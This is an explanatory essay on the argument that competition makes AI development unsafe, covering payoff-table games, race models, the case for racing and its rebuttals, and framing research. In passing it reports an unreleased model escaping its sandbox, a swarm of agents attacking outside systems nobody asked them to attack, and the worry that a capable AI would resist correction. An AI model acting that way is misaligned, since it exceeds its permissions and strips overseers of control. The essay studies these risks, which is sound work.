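# Explaining the AI race to the public and to experts: framing, persuasion and the risks of oversimplifying

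## What is the argument that competition makes AI development unsafe?

The race argument is that competition pushes developers to build powerful AI faster than they can make it safe, even when all of them would prefer to go slower. The developers are mainly a handful of American and Chinese companies. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Governments are also involved, since they buy AI, regulate it and watch what rival governments are doing with it. Making AI safe involves several things, most importantly alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

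Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside made an early version of this argument for a wide audience in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They sorted the dangers of AI into four groups: malicious use, accidents inside organisations, "rogue" AIs that escape control, and what they called the AI race. They examined armies and companies separately and concluded that in both cases, choices that make sense for each participant can add up to disaster for everyone. In their view, failing to stop such races would be "the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe". Their evidence for a corporate race was thin by today's standards, consisting largely of analogies with older industries and remarks by Microsoft executives, such as Satya Nadella's announcement that "a race starts today" when he launched an AI search engine in February 2023.

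By 2026, people inside AI companies were making the argument themselves. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to set a common pace. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September.

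### The steps

1. Powerful AI promises large rewards: revenue and market share for companies, economic and military strength for states.
2. Safety work costs time, and a developer who skips some of it can move faster.
3. Whoever pauses alone may lose ground to rivals who keep going.
4. So each developer continues, although all of them might prefer a slower pace for everyone.

The claim outsiders most often take on trust is that a race leaves too little time to make AI safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that building very capable AI without regard for its safety is faster and easier than building it safely, and that a race also diverts people and money away from safety research. But extra time helps only if researchers have useful work to do with it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks a slowdown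 made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger.

These steps don't require anyone to be reckless. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who estimate that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, and that holding back carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. The numbers are invented, but people who see defeat as the end of their nation may well accept the 10 percent risk, and their opponents can reason the same way. Connor Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for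 Restraint*, compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game-theory model in which two players would both gain from cooperating but can't rely on each other to do it.

### Economic pressure

Economic pressure pushes AI companies to release and scale quickly as they compete for revenue, investment and market share. Customers can switch to a better model, and investors can fund whoever builds it. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which started as a nonprofit in 2015 so that it would not have to seek a financial return. By 2019 it needed capital to keep up with better-funded rivals, so it adopted a "capped-profit" structure. Some of its safety-minded staff later left and founded Anthropic, whose leaders also decided they had to sell products.

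Anthropic is also the best current example. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, originally committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced that policy and dropped the pledge. In the new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company was using the race argument, almost word for word, as a reason to give up a safety promise. The argument is convenient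 for a company that wants to keep training, though that doesn't make it false. Five months later Kaplan signed the employees' statement asking for a way to slow everyone down together.

Anthropic has nonetheless slowed down on its own. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company delayed the first main phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI had already paused its frontier training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). So it is wrong to tell an audience that no company ever slows down alone. Competition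 seems to affect how long companies wait more than whether they wait. Anthropic's announced minimum of six weeks is far shorter than the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a large difference.

Investors' reactions to a slowdown are less predictable than the argument usually assumes. Martin describes the market's reaction as a strong incentive against slowing for companies preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks did fall in the week of the September announcements. But Anthropic's shares, by then publicly traded, rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news of its delay, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. The rise is weak evidence of how investors view slowing, because it covers only one morning and the same announcement proposed a law that would also bind Anthropic's rivals.

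Staff can push companies towards caution as well as speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei reports that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies became interested in the practice once candidates told them so. He calls this a "race to the top", while granting that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He is not neutral about his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible, and a fair account of economic pressure has to include it.

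### Military pressure

States face military pressure to build or adopt AI because a rival may gain an advantage from it. This pressure works through a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe and respond in kind. Suppose one country expands its military AI purely for defence. Its rival cannot see what the systems are for, so it plans for the worst and expands too. The first country then takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Rendall and colleagues think AI makes the dilemma worse than planes or missiles did, because AI is hard to count and estimates of what it can do are often wrong. Two governments can look at the same technology and disagree about who is ahead.

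The US Department of War (2026) provides an unusually blunt example. In a memorandum of 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders that military AI "is going to be a race for the foreseeable future" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define imperfect alignment. He asked for the latest commercial models to be available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements not set by statute. In remarks that appear in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he listed test and evaluation among the barriers the department now treats as "operational risks".

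The memorandum shows a government explicitly choosing speed over caution. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, since it mostly concerns the adoption of AI that companies have already built. It also doesn't establish that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, but they fear that it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. Mistrust already hinders proposals to slow down. China dismissed the American companies' September plan as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

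Commercial and geopolitical pressures mix. Associated Press reporters wrote in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that American companies compete for customers with the approval of a White House that does not want to lose its edge over China. A company that wants lighter rules can therefore appeal to national security, and a government that wants better weapons can rely on commercial competition to produce the underlying models.

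### The outcomes people fear

If competition leads developers to cut corners on AI, the consequences could be worse than the usual recall or lawsuit, because AI might become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice. One danger is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop powerful AI systems. This could happen even if the systems were not hostile or conscious. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if nobody switches it off, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist correction.

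An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Most wars, and many other terrible events, don't meet that definition, so Rendall and colleagues distinguish three dangers of racing: a rival may overtake you, the competition may start a war, or everyone may lose control of the technology. Arms races have always carried the first two dangers. Losing control to the weapon itself is a new danger, and it would harm the winner too.

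An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. Better AI would do better research, which would produce even better AI. How fast this would happen depends on the mathematics of growth, which researchers still dispute.

If progress is steady, a country three months behind can catch up or live with the gap, but if the leader's AI starts improving itself quickly, those three months might decide who holds power afterwards. Safety researchers might also most need to stop and check during those months. This acceleration is one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down. The other is an incident in the summer of 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

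### How to tell whether a message has worked

A frame presents an issue in a way that makes some features prominent and suggests a conclusion. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, commented in *Pacing the Frontier* that the world is in a "deadly race" like a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", which suggests that everyone should stop feeding the reaction. Hegseth also describes a race, but one with a winner, which suggests running faster. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, writing for OpenAI in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), look at AI development through commercial, national and human "lenses". Competition appears mainly good through the commercial lens because it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. They have a point, and a listener who values those things will not take the word "competition" to mean a problem.

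Researchers test frames with message experiments, in which they randomly assign people to different messages and compare how they answer questions afterwards. One group might read about companies cutting corners, another about rivalry with China, and a third nothing. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the messages. How to interpret that difference depends on what the researchers asked.

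Agreement is easier to measure and to get than salience or action. A respondent only has to read a sentence such as "AI companies should slow down" and tick a box. Salience is how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about, and it can stay low even when agreement is nearly universal. Someone may sincerely want AI companies to slow down and still vote based on rent and health care. Action, such as writing to a representative, giving money, changing a vote or turning down a job, requires people to give something up. A survey that asks whether people would act records only what they say they would do.

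The companies show the same gap between agreement and action. Over one weekend in September, their leaders agreed that development should slow. Anthropic acted by delaying training, which shortened its lead by weeks, and the company measures that lead in months. An experiment that shifts agreement by several points may therefore have changed nothing that a politician or a chief executive would notice.

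### Why the argument is hard to convey

The race argument attributes the danger to competitive pressure rather than to any one actor, which makes it hard to tell as a story. Hendrycks and colleagues classed malicious use as an "intentional" cause of risk and the AI race as an "environmental/structural" one. In their fictional arms race, the generals who hand their retaliation systems to AI would all prefer a world with less automation, but they don't trust the other side to hold back. The paper's historical examples are more vivid. Ford rushed out the Pinto with a fuel tank that could explode in rear collisions, and Boeing, under pressure from Airbus, put an inadequately tested control system into an aircraft that crashed twice and killed 346 people. But each example has a guilty company, so a reader can easily conclude that the remedy is to punish bad firms or trust good ones, when the argument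 is that good intentions may not be enough under competitive pressure.

The other difficulty is that the same facts can support either slowing down together or trying to get there first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay Rendall and colleagues criticise, accepted that misaligned AI was a serious danger but concluded that the United States should compete fiercely, because a comfortable lead could later give it time for safety work. Amodei wants to slow down but rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", since "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, resuming only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race.

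Amodei and Lifland hardly disagree about the race itself. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and Lifland also thinks the lead is far too short for one country to slow down for long. They disagree about how much time is needed to make AI safe. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, which makes a deal with China central to the plan. Amodei hopes that one or two extra years would help a lot. Even that is longer than the lead he describes, which is presumably why he also wants talks with China, along with continued limits on exports to it.

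The four steps leave all of this out. A listener who distrusts Beijing and hears only that rivals are close behind and that whoever pauses may lose ground can reasonably conclude that the United States should hurry. To reach the opposite conclusion, the listener must also believe that winning would not protect the winner from a system nobody controls, and that an agreement to slow down could hold.

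## What do short versions of the race argument leave out?

The shortest version of the race argument is that rivals are racing and whoever slows down loses, so nobody can slow down. The conclusion depends on unstated assumptions about what the racers stand to gain and lose. A small game with invented numbers shows how much it depends on them.

### A game for two developers

Two equally capable AI developers each choose to be careful or fast. Building powerful AI first is worth 100. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, and if only one is fast, the fast one always wins. Careful development is safe. When a fast developer wins, there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster. In a disaster, the winner gets no prize and each developer loses D.

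Suppose D is 50. If both developers are careful, each can expect 50. If only one goes fast, it has an 80 percent chance of gaining 100 and a 20 percent chance of losing 50, an average of 70. Its careful rival has only the same 20 percent chance of losing 50, an average of -10. If both go fast, each can expect 30. Each developer does better by going fast whatever the other does, expecting 70 instead of 50 against a careful rival and 30 instead of -10 against a fast one. So both go fast and expect 30 each, when they could have expected 50 by both being careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and most short versions of the argument assume it.

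A worse disaster changes the game:

| | Disaster costs 50 | Disaster costs 200 | Disaster costs 200 and a second racer doubles its likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50 each | 50 each | 50 each |
| One fast | 70 for the fast one, -10 for the careful one | 40 and -40 | 40 and -40 |
| Both fast | 30 each | 0 each | -50 each |

In the middle column, racing against a careful rival yields 40, which is less than the 50 from being careful too, so neither developer has a reason to race as long as each trusts the other to be careful. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. With these numbers, though, a developer should be careful only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will be. A developer who expects the rival to race should race as well, because racing then yields 0 and being careful yields -40.

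That last piece of advice assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If two racers push each other into cutting more corners, and this raises the chance of disaster to 40 percent, racing yields -50 and being careful yields -40, so being careful is better even against a rival who is certain to race.

Small disagreements about the odds of disaster matter too. In the middle column, a developer that puts the chance at 15 percent instead of 20 expects 55 from racing alone, so it would race even against a rival it trusted completely. Nobody can currently measure the real risk to within five percentage points, so two developers could agree about the stakes and both reason correctly, yet still make opposite choices.

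Calling AI development a race therefore doesn't settle what a racer should do. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a compatible result with a more elaborate set of games. It finds that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

### When rivals know too much about each other

Developers choose from a range of safety levels, not just two. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team picks a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Each team also has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team with the highest value of c - s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 - s.

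A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 - e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The calculation is easiest when no team knows any capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. The cut also adds a risk of disaster, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, and with n teams the chance of that is 1 in n. The gain and the added risk balance at s = µ/(en), with s capped at 1. Teams are therefore less safe when they dislike each other more, when there are more of them, and when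 cutting corners matters more relative to skill.

Surprisingly, the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, the paper's formulas give no risk if neither team knows either capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if both know both. A team that learns it is weak takes risks to make up for it. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes risks if it sees a runner-up close behind. With no information, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk from zero to 60 percent.

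There are exceptions. When enmity (e) is low and skill (µ) matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. With two teams and both e and µ at 0.5, the risk is 67 percent if teams know everyone's capability and 78 percent if they know only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams take risks and they are less likely to win when there are many teams.

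Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, so this is not an argument for secrecy in general. The dangerous information in their model is about who is ahead, since every team already knows how likely a disaster is at each level of safety. Real developers don't know that, and learning it might slow them down. RAND, an American research organisation, modelled the problem in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) and concluded that incentives will keep favouring speed until coordination rests on common knowledge of the global risks. Telling a government that its rival is three months behind may therefore have the opposite effect to telling it that neither side can control the technology.

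### Companies and states

A speaker who talks only of "the race" leaves out a difference between companies and states, and so hides the part of the problem that ordinary law could fix. If American companies cut corners because their rivals do, Congress can make them all stop. States have no government above them that can do this, and Rendall and colleagues note that regulating a race to the bottom is hard outside the borders of a sovereign state.

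The evidence for corner-cutting is also mostly about companies. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies allowing them to relax their safeguards if others did. He also notes that companies used to hold back some finished models for many months for testing, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks. He attributes the change partly to better procedures and partly to competition, but doesn't say how much to each.

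A company also has less to lose than the public. It can go bankrupt, but it can't lose more than it has, so it may be playing the game in the left-hand column while everyone else faces the one in the middle. Katja Grace, who has surveyed hundreds of AI researchers about the risks, pointed out this gap in *Time* in 2023, writing that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while the researchers and investors involved may care very much.

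### Using today's AI and building superintelligence

Armies can adopt AI without anyone racing to build superintelligence, and the Pentagon memorandum was mostly about adoption. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a race needs a finish line, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. The finish line it describes is a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. An army that is slow to use AI for logistics or targeting may suffer badly, but it can usually catch up.

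Military AI poses different dangers from the race to build superintelligence. Rendall and his co-authors worry that faster weapons will leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and that a nuclear state losing ground might hand launch decisions to software. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. A rule that only humans may order a nuclear launch would help with this danger, but it would do nothing about a company training a superintelligence. An audience that hears both described as one race may support a remedy for the wrong problem.

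### A lead and a lasting advantage

Reaching a level of AI capability first matters much less if rivals reach it soon afterwards. Supporters of racing seem to assume that at some level, AI lets its owner dominate anyone even one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think dominance may require a much larger gap, so that a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

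A large lead over rivals is also hard to gain. Rivals can steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) or train their own models on its answers. Desperate rivals can sabotage or bomb the data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say none of this is conclusive, since AI may also help companies secure their systems.

Nuclear weapons make lasting dominance harder still. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Brundage, doubts that even an attacker with AGI could reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike. The attacker couldn't rehearse the operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and disconnect systems from networks. If Fearon is right, the winner of the race could become much richer and stronger than its rival and still not dare to invade it.

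### Racing and believing that others race

A country's leaders can respond to a race that isn't happening. Karl Mueller, another contributor to that collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whatever its actual state. A government may strike first if it wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain the power to disarm it.

The United States and China may not be racing to superintelligence at all. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which a government in a race for survival would be unlikely to do. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also pointed to low government investment in the most advanced systems and to researchers who still moved between leading labs and countries. This is good evidence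 against a secret state crash programme, but it shows much less about rivalry between companies, which clearly exists. Governments could also change course quickly if they came to believe the story of a race, which American companies and officials do most to spread.

### The case for racing

People who want their country to race don't necessarily think AI is safe. The best-known case for racing is *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of the essay series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who doesn't think AI is safe.

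Aschenbrenner argues that a moderate technological lead can decide a war. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with weapons 20 or 30 years more advanced destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the coalition's did. He disagrees with Fearon about nuclear weapons, arguing that better sensors might find submarines, swarms of tiny drones might disable missiles on the ground, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every missile that got through.

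He thinks American restraint wouldn't remove the danger, because China could still build superintelligence. China builds power stations much faster than the United States, can make adequate chips, and could steal whatever else it needs from poorly guarded American labs. A dictatorship with superintelligence might last forever, since robot police and soldiers don't join coups or popular revolts.

Aschenbrenner also has a serious argument against treaties. Cold War agreements worked partly because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. An agreement not to build superintelligence would be more like an agreement to own no nuclear weapons, where the first side to cheat would gain an enormous advantage. If a few months' lead were decisive, neither side could safely trust the other.

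He therefore treats a lead as a means to safety. A two-month lead would leave the United States no margin for caution, but a two-year lead would let it stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check its systems. Once its victory was clear, it could offer to stay out of China's affairs and share the benefits, in return for China's agreement to rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

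The small game can show why this position appeals to people who take disaster seriously. In the original version, a developer whose rival won only missed the prize, and being careful was always the better choice in the right-hand column of the table. Suppose instead that the loser also loses another 100 when a rival succeeds. Now two careful developers each average 0, a lone racer expects 40 and leaves its rival with -120, and two racers get -80 each. Racing is the better choice whatever the other developer does, even though the disaster is just as bad as before. Being careful becomes the better choice again only if each developer would lose more than 400 in a disaster. Much of the disagreement about racing is over how much worse it would be to lose control of AI than to live under a rival who controls it, and how likely each outcome is.

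In "Racing Toward Clarity", her chapter of the collection on AGI and security, the political scientist Sarah Kreps also favours speed, though less strongly and for a different reason. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when states can't tell what their rivals have or intend. Between 1945 and 1962, American and Soviet uncertainty about each other contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Getting through that period faster would leave fewer chances for a fatal misjudgement, provided that governments could watch each other's progress. AGI itself might then help by simulating how a blockade or sanctions would play out before anyone tried them.

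### The replies

Grace replies in *Time* that the usual picture of an arms race leaves out a possible winner, the AI itself. If the AI might take over, rushing can be the losing move even for a selfish player. She compares the developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person sprints, reasoning that someone else might sprint anyway, and less carefully.

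Three years later, Grace (2026) responded in *AI as a Trojan horse race* to the obvious objection that developers are racing. She agreed that they are, but argued that people can race even when it isn't in their interest. Her new comparison is to cities hauling giant wooden horses through their own gates, each afraid that an enemy will get the treasure first, and none knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A city can't learn what is inside the horses from how hard its neighbour is pulling. The image is easy to remember and, as she intended, separates what people do from what is in their interest. But it can't show that the horses hold soldiers, and someone who thinks alignment is going well will keep racing.

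Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant most of what supporters of racing believe: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would bring a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who gets it, and that others are racing or will. Even so, they argue, solving alignment would address only one of five possible catastrophes, a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. The others are misuse by whoever controls the AI, a preventive war, a cascade of social breakdowns, and a gradual transfer of power to machines as people come to depend on them. Those call for laws, agreements and institutions, which take time to build however capable the AI is. And if a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

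The argument proceeds through a series of payoff tables, in which only the order of the numbers matters. At first, a lone racer gets 4, mutual restraint gives each side 3, mutual racing gives each side 2, and being left behind gives 0, which is a prisoner's dilemma. The payoff for mutual racing then drops to 1 because of the added risks, and the lone racer's payoff drops to 3 because dominance is doubtful. Finally, the payoff for mutual restraint rises to 5, since cooperation would make everyone safer, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

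A critic could fairly say that the paper's numbers assume its conclusion. More importantly, racing is still the better response to a racing rival in the final table, by 1 to 0. The paper takes no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. It treats such certainty as unrealistic, on the grounds that one side's restraint makes the other less likely to race. That may be true, but this is the case that worries Aschenbrenner, and a listener who is already sure that Beijing will race will notice the gap. The version of the game in which a second racer doubles the danger partly fills that gap for people who believe the extra danger is real and large.

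Rendall and colleagues' reply to Aschenbrenner (October 2026) is more political. His plan depends on the United States reaching superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then getting China to accept its terms or overthrowing the Chinese government without unbearable losses. It also depends on a US government that would use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. An American monopoly could still end in dictatorship, since an American leader could use the same tools at home. Aschenbrenner's offer of non-interference partly addresses these objections, but Beijing would have to believe it when China was weakest.

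A simpler problem with his plan today is that it depends on a lead of about two years, at least twice what Amodei thinks American companies usually have. Aschenbrenner would presumably answer that better security and tighter chip controls could lengthen the lead. Until they do, the actual situation is closer to his account of a tight race, with no margin for caution, than to his account of a comfortable lead.

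Rendall and his co-authors suggest that countries share safety research even if they can agree on nothing else. No state gains from a rival losing control of its AI, and during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This is probably the easiest form of cooperation to persuade a hawk to accept. But sharing research can also make racing tempting again. In the middle column of the game, halving the chance of disaster to 10 percent raises a lone racer's expected payoff from 40 to 70.

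A different weak point in Kreps's argument is her assumption that rivals can see each other's test results and the scale of their training. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a race to make developers more secretive, and Kreps grants that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, because the side that reveals more may lose out. Even if states did become more open, the model in *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that knowing a rival is close behind can make developers less careful. Both claims could be true, since the same information might reassure generals and make engineers rush. Kreps also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it comes much sooner, the murky period will be short anyway, and there is less reason to speed up to shorten it.

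### Why agreeing to slow down is hard

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. Each was in effect telling the others that he would be careful if they were. That is the right thing to say in a stag hunt, but it is easy to say, and a company that needs to be 80 percent sure its rivals will be careful will want to see what they are actually training.

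Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. According to Huamani's Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, which would reduce the value customers get for their money. The plaintiffs describe the July statement by AI company employees, which explained why nobody could slow down alone, as an early stage of the alleged coordination.

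The plaintiffs object to what they call "collective restraint". According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, fears AI spinning out of human control as much as many safety advocates do, but he thinks private deals between profit-seeking companies make that more likely. His worry is reasonable, because competitors who agree to release less have often done so to raise prices, and a customer can't easily tell a safety pause from a cartel. Whether four public statements amount to an agreement is for the court to decide.

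If the plaintiffs are right about the law, companies can either slow down alone and risk being overtaken or wait for a government to act. Amodei, who had anticipated this problem, wrote in his essay that it would help if the government mediated talks between the labs "or at least enable[d]" them, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. The leaders had agreed on the goal within a day, but Altman differed on the first step, saying that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

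Any deal between the four would also leave out Meta and the Chinese developers, who could gain ground while the others held back. A deal that included China would be hard to check. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection that includes Kreps's chapter, explain that military and civilian AI are often nearly identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a club, which they call an "AI cartel", to enforce common standards, such as distinct hardware that would make military systems recognisable. Washington could remove the antitrust risk of a deal between companies by ordering all American developers to slow down, but it would then have to decide how far to trust China, which it can't regulate or sue.

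## Who tells the story of an AI race, and what has it been used for?

The people who describe the AI race in public tell at least four versions of the story, each with its own policy conclusion. They disagree about whether China is racing at all, and the answer partly determines whether Washington should trust China in a deal.

### Four versions of the race

One version of the story is that America must win. In January 2025, the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen wrote, in an essay opposing AI safety rules, that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China "wins global dominance". The journalist Yi-Ling Liu quotes both in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation for the AI policy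 publication Transformer. People who tell this version generally want more data centres, more military AI and fewer rules. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note.

Some of these people hold what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the "dominance doctrine". It predicts that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will be able to disarm everyone else easily, and it assumes that the winner can control that AI.

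Others also expect AI to advance quickly, but say that everyone must stop because they think people would lose control of a superintelligence no matter who built it. In the subtitle of one paper, Anthony Aguirre argues for "choosing not to develop superhuman general-purpose artificial intelligence". Rendall and colleagues list the paper among calls for international restrictions or a worldwide moratorium.

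Another view is that the race is mostly between companies rather than countries. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that the race to AGI "is being run between U.S. companies", which use "the spectre of Chinese AGI" to justify it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke want Washington to act on what they see as strong Chinese interest in cooperating on AI risks. Their account also implies that ordinary American law could apply to most of the competitors.

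In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He concludes that governments should stop acting on this story before it comes true.

His claim is only that the Chinese government's supposed race to reach superintelligence first is a fiction. Chinese companies can compete hard for customers without their government being in such a race. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he also calls it plausible that AI will at some point let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

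The same person can tell different versions of the story. Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* in the same year as his advertisement, and it warned that several powers gambling on a loss of control would be playing "global Russian roulette". Altman and Amodei both called for a slowdown in September 2026, but they had earlier said that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do.

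### How the story spread

Talk of an AI arms race was rare until 2016. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding noted in 2018 that a Google search for the phrase found fewer than 300 results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by the time they wrote. In 2017, China's government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that the nation that led in AI would "become the ruler of the world".

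In an early response, *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated talk of a race as a risk separate from the risks of actually racing. Together, the rhetoric and the racing could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. But they wrote that the rhetoric reflected "real shifts in strategy", since companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced ambitious goals.

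A year later, Paul Scharre (2019) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington defence think tank, raised the same worry in the Foreign Affairs essay *Killer Apps*. He argued that the arms-race story rested on a mistaken view of the risks and created new ones.

AGI became the goal of the race later, under President Biden. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo describes how officials who had worried in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI came to worry mainly about China. In October 2022 the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips.

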